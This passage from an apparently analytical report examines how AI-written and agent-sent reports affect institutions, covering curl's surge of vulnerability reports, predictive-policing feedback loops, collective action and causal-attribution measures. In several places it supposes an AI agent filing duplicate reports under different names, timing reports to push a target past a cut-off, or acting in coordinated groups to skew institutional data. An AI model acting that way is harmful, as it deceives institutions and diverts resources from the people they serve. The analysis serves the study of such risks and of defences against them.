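Within weeks the reports became much better and more frequent. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15% to 16% as real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs. By late May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a Stenberg post quoted in Willison's *26th May 2026*.

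Accurate reports were harder to deal with than junk because each one deserved a proper look. According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days of work. He also cites an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

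The maintainers closed the channel for all of July, a break Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). They feared a surge of reports when they reopened on August 3, but only seven came in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability (Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of August 8, 2026). But for a stretch in October, about ten new reports arrived each day, and Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026 describes spending most of a week sorting, fixing and dismissing them.

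The curl project could not simply ignore AI-written reports. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) explains that all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding few months had involved AI to some extent, and that they were typically correct. Dismissing minor flaws would not have settled the matter either, because if curl declines to register a real vulnerability in the public catalogue that the industry uses, the reporter can appeal and another body will register it.

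Instead, curl changed its procedures. From October 26 it asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit such flaws. The project also limited each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.

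The next large batch of reports came from a service curl had enrolled in, through which Anthropic scans important open-source software. On November 5, an automated email arrived with 45 suspected vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, considers the reports high in quality but thinks they classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. On November 18, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

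By then the team had also raised its standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. That standard now applies to people who find minor flaws by hand too, although other people's reports prompted it. So the reports changed curl's decisions even when they persuaded no one, because they led the team to change its rules and took time that maintainers would have spent on development.

This evidence comes from one project, and mostly from one maintainer's account. But when Stenberg asked around in April, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend.

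### Fairer access and its limits

Some of these changes are improvements. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI use in areas with fewer graduates (19.9% of complaint text, against 17.4% elsewhere). Shin and colleagues found that people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely, on average, than others to get relief. If companies had been turning down valid complaints because they were badly written, AI partly corrected an existing bias. Shin and colleagues suggest that the bureau build writing help into its own form. Curl's users also benefit when somebody finds and fixes a real bug.

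Whether one sender's improved result harms other senders depends on the institution. A bank can refund one more customer without refusing another, but in the city example, a sender who gains displaces someone else.

Fixed capacity limits the total number of visits, but not one sender's share of them. Human review can protect other people's share if reviewers see enough of the queue. Curl's maintainers read all 45 of the scanner's reports and rejected 40 of its claims. Reviewers who see only the top of a software-ranked list can reject bad reports there, but they will miss good ones ranked lower.

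The advantage may also fade as AI writing becomes normal. If an agent had written all 100 reports in the city example, each would again have a 40% chance. Shin and colleagues' data on complaint outcomes end in March 2024, when their strict test classed just under 10% of complaints as AI-written. Companies may since have learned to give less weight to polished writing.

### Human senders and autonomous agents

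Very little of this evidence comes from agents acting alone. Weiss's program submitted comments by itself, but he chose the target and the argument, and the program was far simpler than a modern agent. Anthropic's scanner finds flaws and emails them automatically, but only to projects that have signed up. The complainants Shin and colleagues studied had their own grievances, and most of curl's other reports came from people running AI tools.

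Good presentation probably still helps when the sender is an AI agent, because a reader who sees only the text will respond to it the same way whoever sent it. The 6.9-point gain may not hold, though, because a bank can look up the complainant's account and is likely to reject a complaint with no customer behind it, however well it reads. A police tip line or a public consultation often has nothing comparable to check, so the same agent might do better there.

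Agents could also change who complains. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully capture people who would never have complained without AI. An agent that finds an overcharge, writes the complaint and files it removes nearly all the effort, so it could bring in many more of these people than a program that only improves a draft.

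## What do predictive-policing studies show about feedback loops?

A report can affect an institution's decisions long after staff have dealt with it if the institution uses past records to plan future work. In predictive policing, software uses the times, places and types of past crimes to forecast where crime is most likely to happen next, and directs patrols there. What the patrols find may then enter the records used for the next forecast. This creates a feedback loop, in which the system's decisions shape the data that guide its later decisions. Researchers have analyzed such loops mathematically, simulated them with data from several cities, and tested parts of them on real patrols.

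### Discovered and reported incidents

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers observe themselves where the system sends them, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, for instance by calling 911. The paper separates the two because only discovered incidents depend directly on where patrols go. If the software sends every patrol to one side of town, officers will discover crimes only there, but people on the other side can still report them.

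The mix of reported and discovered incidents varies with the crime. Burglary victims often call the police, but drug users have no reason to report themselves, so records of drug crime depend heavily on where officers looked. An AI agent's message to the police counts as a reported incident, and if the police send a patrol in response, anything the officers then notice counts as a discovered one.

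### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used forecasting software on drug crime. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city. But in police records, two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

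Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest vendors, on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The simulated patrols did not change the records, so the software was reproducing a skew already in them, without any feedback.

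Another run of the simulation tested for feedback by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The extra crimes went into the data for later days, and the predicted crime rate in targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The simulation shows that a feedback loop follows if patrols find more crime where they are sent. It doesn't show how much more they find, because the 20% was an assumption.

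PredPol has said that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences in its forecasts. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also included crime reports that led to no arrest. She said that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison, and that the feedback loop would make the data unrepresentative even if they started out representative.

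### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn model from probability theory. In their example, a town has one patrol and two areas, A and B. The urn holds one ball for every recorded crime, marked with the area where it happened. Each morning the police draw a ball at random, send the patrol to the area marked on it, and put the ball back. They add another ball for that area only if the patrol discovers a crime there.

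A's share of the balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the patrol goes to A. The aim is for an area with 30% of the crime to get 30% of the patrols.

Suppose first that a patrol has the same chance, λ, of discovering a crime in either area. If the urn holds *n*<sub>A</sub> balls for A and *n*<sub>B</sub> for B, the chance of adding an A ball today is the chance of going to A times the chance of finding a crime there:

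λ × *n*<sub>A</sub>/(*n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>)

The chance for B has the same form. Because λ is the same for both areas, it affects how often the police add a ball but not which area the ball is for. When they add one, it is for A with probability *n*<sub>A</sub>/(*n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>), which is A's existing share. So on average the share stays where it started, even if the starting records were badly unrepresentative. Officers who go to A 60% of the time make about 60% of their discoveries there, which seems to confirm that A was the right place to send them.

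In any one town the share still moves by chance, mostly early on, when a single ball makes a big difference. It then settles at a value that differs from town to town. These final values follow a beta distribution, Beta(*n*<sub>A</sub>, *n*<sub>B</sub>), which lies between 0 and 1 and has the starting share as its average. The share does not converge to one half, even though the two areas have equal crime.

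If the discovery rates differ, they no longer cancel. The next added ball is for A with probability

λ<sub>A</sub>*n*<sub>A</sub>/(λ<sub>A</sub>*n*<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub>*n*<sub>B</sub>)

Ensign and colleagues show that when patrols are allocated according to the crime earlier patrols found, the area with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol, however small the difference. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, B should get about 52% of patrols but ends up with 100%. This happens because A's share of newly found crime is always below its present share of patrols, so its share of patrols tends to keep falling.

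The runaway can take a very long time, however. Ignoring chance, a town that starts with ten balls for each area would need about 1,400 recorded crimes before B's share reached 60%, and hundreds of billions before it reached 90%. The runaway is much faster when the rates differ more or when the system discards old records, because new discoveries then make up more of the data. Ensign and colleagues tested this with the Oakland estimates, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the busier of two areas came to receive all the patrols, although its fair share was 57%.

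### A worked example: five extra reports

Suppose two areas have equal crime rates and the urn starts with ten balls for each. On average, each area gets half of the patrols. If an outsider sends five extra reports about area A before the first draw and the police record them, the urn then holds 15 balls for A and 10 for B. A's expected long-run share of patrols rises to 15/25, or 60%, even if the outsider never sends another report.

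A's expected share stays at 60% instead of drifting back. The next ball is for A with probability 0.6, which gives A 16 of 26, and for B with probability 0.4, which leaves A with 15 of 26. The average is 0.6 × 16/26 + 0.4 × 15/26 = 15.6/26, or 60%, and the same holds at every later step. Over 1,000 days, the five reports bring A about 100 extra patrols that would otherwise have gone to B. In the city-inspection example, by contrast, added reports affected only one week's draw.

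Deleting old records would not necessarily help. If the police deleted records at random until none of the sender's five remained, A's expected share would still be 60%, because the patrols those five attracted would have produced new records.

The shift would also be hard to see in any one town. In 95% of towns, A would settle at between 29% and 71% of the patrols without the extra reports and between 41% and 78% with them, so a town where A gets 60% could easily belong to either group.

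### Correcting for where patrols went

Ensign and colleagues propose recording a smaller share of discoveries in areas that patrols visit more often. When a patrol discovers a crime, the police draw a second ball and add the new record only if that ball is for the other area. If A has 60% of the balls, they keep 40% of the discoveries in A and 60% of those in B. The chance of adding an A ball is then 0.6 × λ × 0.4, and the chance of adding a B ball is 0.4 × λ × 0.6. These chances are equal, as are the crime rates. With unequal rates, the chances would be in the ratio λ<sub>A</sub> to λ<sub>B</sub>, so the urn would settle on the true proportions.

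The drawback is that the police discard at least half of their discoveries, which slows learning. They could instead keep every discovery and give less weight to those from places where patrols are common, as survey statisticians do with groups they have oversampled.

Real systems usually also include incidents reported by residents. These reports come from both areas regardless of where the patrol goes, so they move the estimate back towards the true rates. In the equal-rates example, any steady flow of representative reports eventually returns A's expected share to 50%, even without the correction. The table shows how that share changes after the five extra reports, and its last column gives discoveries and residents' reports equal weight.

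| Total records in the urn | Discoveries only | Discoveries only, corrected | Discoveries and residents' reports, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 50 | 60% | 55% | 56% |
| 125 | 60% | 52% | 53% |
| 250 | 60% | 51% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 50% | 51% |

When crime rates differ between areas, residents' reports prevent a runaway feedback loop but leave an error. For the Oakland area whose fair share of patrols was 57%, the formula for data that mixes discoveries and reports gives about 60%. To remove the error, the police have to apply the correction only to discoveries and count residents' reports in full.

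Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction on PredPol's algorithm by filtering the records it received, and repeated a simulated year 300 times. The allocation of patrols varied widely from run to run without the filter, but with it the allocation stayed around the correct share, though it still varied.

All of this assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much of it there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is uneven and that their remedy might then fail. It would certainly not stop an agent that persistently sends extra reports. If crime is equal in both areas and the agent keeps reports from A at twice their normal number, a system that relies on reports alone will send A two-thirds of its patrols for as long as the agent continues, even without a feedback loop.

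### Evidence from real patrols

The simulations depend on the assumptions that officers find more crime where the software sends them, that those crimes enter the forecasting data, and that patrols don't prevent much crime. Field studies suggest that each assumption holds only in some places.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. Officers did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had picked the boxes.

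The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when analysts did. The algorithm's boxes had about twice as many arrests as the analysts' boxes, but they also had more crime. Arrests per crime were lower in the algorithm's boxes in one division and about the same in the other two.

This is a field result, but a weak test of feedback. Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, and his colleagues point out that the algorithm forecast burglary and car theft from crimes reported mostly by the public, so arrests did not feed into it. The same divisions also switched between the analysts and the algorithm from day to day, so any distortion that built up in the crime records over several months would probably have affected both.

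Arrests may also be too rare to drive a feedback loop. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) describes a trial in Pittsburgh in which officers made four arrests during 20,000 hot-spot patrols. Serious violent crime fell by 24% in long-standing hot spots and 34% in temporary ones. If patrols deter crime in this way, victims have less to report, so the forecast for that place falls instead of rising.

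*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides the best field evidence on the direction of the feedback loop. In November 2019, a US jurisdiction with more than a million people added two kinds of burglary to the crimes its PredPol software used, which changed the boxes officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received before the change with similar boxes that they would have received later without the change.

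Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes. Recorded traffic incidents appeared to rise, probably because officers notice more of them when present. The direction of the loop therefore depends on which crimes the software counts. A forecast built on serious crime would tend to send patrols elsewhere next time, while one built on traffic incidents would tend to send them back. Racial disparities in arrests also widened. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, and there was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose.

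Few outsiders have been able to examine the forecasts because, as The Markup (2021) reported, the companies had not released their raw data. The Markup analysed predictions that PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, had supplied to police departments in 38 US jurisdictions. According to *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), the predictions disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. A feedback loop could have caused that pattern, but so could differences in crime or in how often people report it.

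In a newer study, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, treating the city's recorded crimes as the crimes that actually occurred. They compared PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime, two officers had a 75% chance, and so on. Residents reported 40% of crimes in some versions of the simulation and none in others.

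Feedback loops appeared with both methods. PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings, and in most of them it divided patrols more evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues conclude that its bias grew faster, though on one measure the bias grew fastest with a hot-spot method that used only the past month's records. In some settings the software over-policed white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. A loop can amplify whatever imbalance the records contain, so its direction is hard to predict without local data. However, the simulations left out the deterrent effect of patrols, which Jabri measured.

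### Unequal reporting

Vendors' main defence is that their software uses victims' reports, which patrols do not directly produce. But victims are much more likely to report crimes in some places than in others.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia. They used a survey of about 10,000 residents to set how much crime each district suffered and what share of it victims reported, which ranged from 13% to 33%. The software then picked 50 hot spots a day from the reported crimes alone. Usaquén had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting, and the software predicted only about 20% as many hot spots there as existed. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes, it predicted 126% as many as existed. The simulation fed no data from patrols back into the software, so unequal reporting caused the whole error.

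Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate. This made the number of hot spots more accurate, but the software could still choose the wrong places within a district because it had no data on where unreported crimes had happened.

Similar gaps exist in real city records. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied reports of problems such as damaged trees in New York and open fire hydrants in Chicago. A city can't normally tell whether a neighbourhood with few reports has few problems or few people who report them. They used duplicate reports to distinguish the two. The first report shows that a problem exists, and the rate of further reports shows how readily people there report. If ten fallen trees each remain for five days after the first report and attract 25 more reports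 in total, people report each tree about once every two days. On average, then, the city first hears of a fallen tree about two days after it falls.

Liu and colleagues found that some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as others, even for similar problems. New Yorkers took an estimated 2.2 days to report a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Slower inspections and repairs added to the gap. After the most dangerous tree problems occurred, the city resolved them within two days in Manhattan but took up to 14 days in Queens.

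An agent could distort this system in two ways by reporting one tree several times under different names. New York's parks department gives priority to problems that more people have reported, so the tree could move up the queue. The neighbourhood would also look quick to report, because the method assumes that people report independently. If the city then used the estimates to help neighbourhoods that are slow to report, as Liu and colleagues suggest, this neighbourhood would get less help.

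Police also filter reports when they record them. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents. People in racially mixed areas were less willing to complain.

Some recent work distinguishes crime from the reporting of crime. In a simulation of Bolivia, *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), victims are more likely to report a crime when trust in the police is higher, so a rise in reports after a reform does not necessarily mean more crime. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas, but cautions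 that an unusual pattern does not prove that crimes are missing from the data. As AI agents make reporting easier, institutions will need the same caution, because a surge in reports from one district may only mean that more people there have an agent.

Police records can be false as well as incomplete. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, by Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, describes forecasting systems built on data from unlawful policing, including falsified reports and planted evidence. The paper uses case studies, mostly of systems that rate people rather than places. In Maricopa County, Arizona, biased records may have reached PredPol software in the city of Mesa, but Akpinar and colleagues say that secrecy about the inputs makes it hard to be sure. The case studies document bad data in real police departments but do not measure how much it changed patrols.

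### How much extra input it takes

The urn example starts with only 20 records, so five more make a large difference. A police force may have hundreds of records for a single place. Brantingham, in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, simulated one location with 620 crimes and added between 2% and 20% more at random times. When the added crimes were below about 5%, or 31 crimes, the change in estimated risk was too small to distinguish from natural variation.

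That is reassuring about occasional errors, but less so about a deliberate sender, because the police could not easily distinguish the sender's effect from natural variation either. Brantingham also notes that places near a cut-off are easiest to move. If patrols go to the 20 riskiest places, a small change in risk scores can replace the place ranked 20th with the one ranked 21st, while the top place will keep its patrol.

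He acknowledges that the results might differ if the added crimes came in clusters. An agent could easily send a cluster, and PredPol's algorithm gives recent crimes more weight. A brief rise in recorded crime can be enough to start a loop, according to *FairSense* (2025), which simulates how such systems behave over long periods.

### What a small coordinated group can do

In the policing studies, the data become skewed without anyone planning it. Research on algorithmic collective action is about people who plan it: users who agree to change the data they give a platform, so that its software learns what they want. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, model this as a mixture. If a fraction α of users takes part, the software learns from

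*P* = α*P*\* + (1 − α)*P*<sub>0</sub>

where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the ordinary data and *P*\* is the data the group has chosen to supply. The aim may be benign. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the examples of winning more listeners for underrepresented artists on a streaming service and raising prices on ride-hailing platforms.

Hardt and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments with freelancers' résumés, that a group's success in influencing software grows rapidly with α, the group's share of the people whose data the software learns from. They conclude that groups of "exceedingly small fractional size" can exert significant control over what the software learns.

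This is possible because a group that supplies a tiny share of all the examples may still supply most of those that matter for its aim. Suppose a regulator trains software on 100,000 complaints. A group sends 1,000 of them, all containing an unusual phrase that appears in only 50 others. The group has sent 1% of all the complaints but 95% of those with the phrase, so the software learns what the phrase indicates almost entirely from the group.

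An institution's staff can limit this control by deciding which complaints were urgent, because the software will then associate the phrase with urgency only if staff treated complaints containing it as urgent. A group might get round this by using the phrase in serious complaints first and in trivial ones later, though it would first need enough serious complaints.

People also find it hard to coordinate. Karan and Vincent (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, found that a group's success rate could fall from 100% to just under 60% when members followed the plan imprecisely. A group twice as large but four times as imprecise did worse than the smaller one. Some people may also leave the work to others, a problem that *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces to older research on collective action. When several groups act at once, their success also depends on how well their goals align, as Battiloro,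 Greiner and colleagues (2026) show for software that sorts items into categories in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*.

Agents could avoid much of this difficulty, because an operator can give a thousand of them the same instruction and they are likely to carry it out more uniformly than a thousand volunteers would.

### What carries over to reports from agents

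The urn model fits best where an institution acts on a report, finds things because it looked, and uses those findings to decide where to look next. A food-safety agency that ranks restaurants by past violations would work this way. If an agent's complaints bring an inspector to a restaurant, and the inspector finds a minor fault that most restaurants have, the fault goes on that restaurant's record and raises its rank for the following year. This can happen even if the complaints were true and the agency has deleted them by then.

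Many decisions have no such loop. When a bank refunds a customer for an overcharge, the refund doesn't lead anyone to look for more overcharges. In other cases, acting on a report removes the reason for further reports, as when a crew clears a fallen tree.

The policing studies also don't include an outsider deliberately trying to influence the software. The skew they examine comes from the police force's own patrols or from residents' habits, neither of which adapts to the software. An agent could adapt by choosing a target just below the cut-off, sending its reports in a quiet week, and stopping once patrols were generating their own records. The institution could respond by checking reports before recording them. None of these studies simulates such tactics and responses, so they don't show how often an agent would succeed.

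The predictive-policing studies suggest that an inspectorate could use its logs to work out how often it visited each place, and give less weight to findings from places it visited more often. It could also choose some visits at random. Either step would weaken the lasting effect of a few early reports, even if nobody had noticed that an agent sent them. A steady stream of selective reports would need a different defence, because the reports themselves would be skewed.

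## When can one outcome be attributed to an agent's input?

Source attribution establishes which agent sent an input, and causal attribution establishes how far that input produced an outcome. Either is possible without the other. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's transcript showed who had sent the tip, but there was no police action to explain. After the Los Angeles air-quality vote, the emails were known to have gone through CiviClick's platform, but nobody could show whether they had changed the result.

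Source attribution depends mainly on whether somebody kept records that identify the sender. Causal attribution also requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent's report. A causal claim can concern a general tendency or a single event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts the claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that David's smoking gave him cancer last year. Similarly, an agent's reports might raise a city's inspection rate on average without having caused the inspection of a particular warehouse.

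### The but-for test

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and injury law. If an agent sends the only report of a blocked exit, and the city would not otherwise have visited, the report is a but-for cause of the visit. The clerk's decision to accept the report and the inspector's decision to go are also but-for causes.

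Whether an outcome can be attributed to an agent's input depends on what we assume the agent would have done instead. Suppose it reported that "staff could be trapped in a fire" when "exit obstructed" would also have brought an inspector. If no inspector would have come without a report, the report is a but-for cause of the visit, but its alarming wording is not.

The but-for test fails when reports duplicate each other. Suppose two reports of the same blocked exit arrive overnight, and the city visits any site with at least one report. Removing either report alone would not prevent the visit, so neither is a but-for cause, even though removing both would prevent it. If the reports came from different companies' agents, each company could truthfully claim that its agent had made no difference.

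The but-for test also fails when an earlier report pre-empts a later one. For example, a neighbour's report opens a case at 9:00, and the software merges the agent's 9:10 report into it. The neighbour's report led to the visit, but without it the agent's report would have opened a case ten minutes later and led to a visit anyway. The test therefore rejects both reports as causes and can't distinguish the one that led to the visit from the one that had no effect.

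According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts hold both people liable when each of two wrongful acts was enough to cause the harm. If one act took effect before the other could, they hold only the person who committed that act liable.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause that handles both situations. An actual cause is the cause of a particular event. They ask whether the outcome would depend on the input if some other circumstances were different, and they restrict which differences count. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes their definitions as by far the most influential, though dozens of papers have tried to improve on them.

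The definition needs a causal model, *M*, which consists of variables and equations that determine their values. A context, *u*, fixes whatever the model takes as given, such as who decided to send a report. For the duplicate reports, let *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> each equal 1 if the corresponding report arrives, and let *V* equal 1 if the city visits. Then *V* = *R*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *R*<sub>2</sub>, where ∨ means "or". The notation [*R*<sub>1</sub> ← 0] means setting *R*<sub>1</sub> to 0 and working out what follows.

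In the original version, which Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, also use, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome *φ* if it meets three conditions:

1. The input and the outcome both occurred: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) ∧ *φ*.
2. The variables can be split into a group *Z*, which contains *X* and the steps leading from it to the outcome, and a group *W*, which contains the rest, so that for some values *x*′ and *w*′:
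   - changing *X* and *W* together prevents the outcome: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*′] ¬*φ*
   - changing only *W* does not prevent it, even if we hold any of the steps in *Z* at their actual values: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *W* ← *w*′, *Z*′ ← *z*\*] *φ* for every subset *Z*′ of *Z*, where *z*\* stands for the actual values.
3. *X* = *x* includes nothing superfluous. Otherwise "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" could count as the cause of a fire.

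In the case of the duplicate reports, if *R*<sub>2</sub> is set to 0, the city visits when *R*<sub>1</sub> is 1 and does not visit when *R*<sub>1</sub> is 0, so the first report is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, the second report is also an actual cause.

To analyse the overtaken report, we add two more variables, one for whether the neighbour's report opened the case and one for whether the agent's did. The neighbour's report passes the test because the visit depends on it when we remove the agent's report. Likewise, the visit depends on the agent's report when we remove the neighbour's. But the second part of condition 2 also requires the visit to happen when we hold the steps at their actual values. The agent's report did not open a case, so if we hold that step fixed and remove the neighbour's report, there is no visit. The agent's report therefore fails the test, and only the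 neighbour's is a cause.

Without those two extra variables, the reports would look identical and both would count as causes. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim holds only relative to a model, and they think people should argue about which model represents the world better. In practice, an investigator would need a log showing which report opened the case, because a list of the reports received would not be enough to tell a duplicate from an overtaken report.

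The original definition can also count too many things as causes. Halpern discusses an engineer who switches a train to the right-hand track. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have arrived either way. Similarly, an agent might send a complaint to the building department when the fire service would also have sent an inspector. Choosing the building department did not cause the inspection. But if the causal model has a variable for whether each department is closed, the original definition counts the choice as a cause, because the choice would have mattered had the fire service been closed.

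Halpern therefore proposed a stricter version in 2015. It lets us hold other circumstances at their actual values, *w*, but never change them, so condition 2 becomes (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬*φ*. Both departments were in fact open, so the choice between them is no longer a cause. The drawback is that neither duplicate report is now a cause by itself; the two together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right, and says the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

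### Degree of responsibility

An actual cause may have been decisive or almost redundant. Chockler and Halpern measure the difference with a degree of responsibility:

1/(*k* + 1)

An input's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the input. An input that is not a cause has a degree of 0, and a but-for cause has a degree of 1 because nothing else has to change. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before the result depended on any one vote, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning voter's degree is 1.

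People seem to reason in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A version of this measure was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how participants assigned responsibility.

### Dividing the credit for one inspection

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a rule for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, in every possible order. Each one's share is the average difference that its arrival makes. With *n* contributors, the share of contributor *j* is

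*s*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over every group that leaves out *j*, |*S*| is the number of contributors in it, and *v*(*S*) is what that group would achieve alone.

Suppose the city inspects a site if it has at least two reports by the end of the day. Three arrive, one from an agent, and the city inspects.

- **But-for test:** Without the agent's report there would still have been two, so it is not a but-for cause.
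- **Degree of responsibility:** If one of the other reports had not arrived, the agent's would have been decisive. So *k* = 1 and the degree of responsibility is 1/2.
- **Shapley value:** A report makes a difference only if it is the second to arrive, which happens in two of the six possible orders. The agent's share is 1/3.

The but-for test determines whether the city would have stayed away if the agent had sent nothing. The degree of responsibility measures how close the agent's report came to being decisive. The Shapley value divides credit or blame into shares that always add up to the whole. Degrees of responsibility need not add up to the whole, and the three here add up to 3/2. The table shows how all three measures change as more people report the same site.

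| Reports received (two needed) | Is the agent's report a but-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | No | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 10 | No | 1/9 | 1/10 |

These answers change if the agent sent two of the three reports under different names. Neither report is a but-for cause on its own, but the agent is, because without both reports the city would have had only one and stayed away. If we treat the senders as the contributors, the agent's Shapley share is 1 and the other sender's is 0. An institution that can't tell who sent its reports would see three independent people and wrongly conclude that no sender was decisive.

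The order in which reports arrive can matter too. If the city had assigned an inspector as soon as the second report came in, and the agent's report was the third, it would have arrived too late to affect the assignment and its degree of responsibility would be 0. The Shapley calculation above would still give it a share of one third, because it averages over all possible orders rather than using the actual one.

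The law would probably count the agent's report as a cause in the end-of-day version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts impose liability where any two of three factors would have been enough. The NESS test is one legal test that gives this result. Under it, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. The agent's report and one other make a sufficient set, and each is necessary to it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the structural definition.

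None of these measures takes into account what the sender knew. Chockler and Halpern measure that separately with the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that someone could have expected before acting. Suppose the agent thought there was a 50% chance that nobody else would report the site, a 30% chance that one other person would, and a 20% chance that two would. Its report would be useless in the first case, decisive in the second and half responsible in the third, so its degree of blame is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.4. Chockler and Halpern point out that a court might instead consider what someone should have known. Their measure does not cover intention.

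### Effects that pass through other people's decisions

In the inspection example, the city follows a fixed rule, but usually a report passes through several people and programs, and each responds to what the previous one did. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to measure how much of an action's effect passes through a particular decision-maker. The paper uses "agent" for any decision-maker, human or software.

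Their main example is a simulated hospital patient with sepsis. An AI system recommends a treatment, and a clinician can override it. If the patient dies, an investigator might calculate the total counterfactual effect of a different recommendation, which is the difference between the expected outcome with that recommendation and the actual outcome:

TCFE = E[*Y*<sub>a</sub> | *τ*] − *τ*(*Y*)

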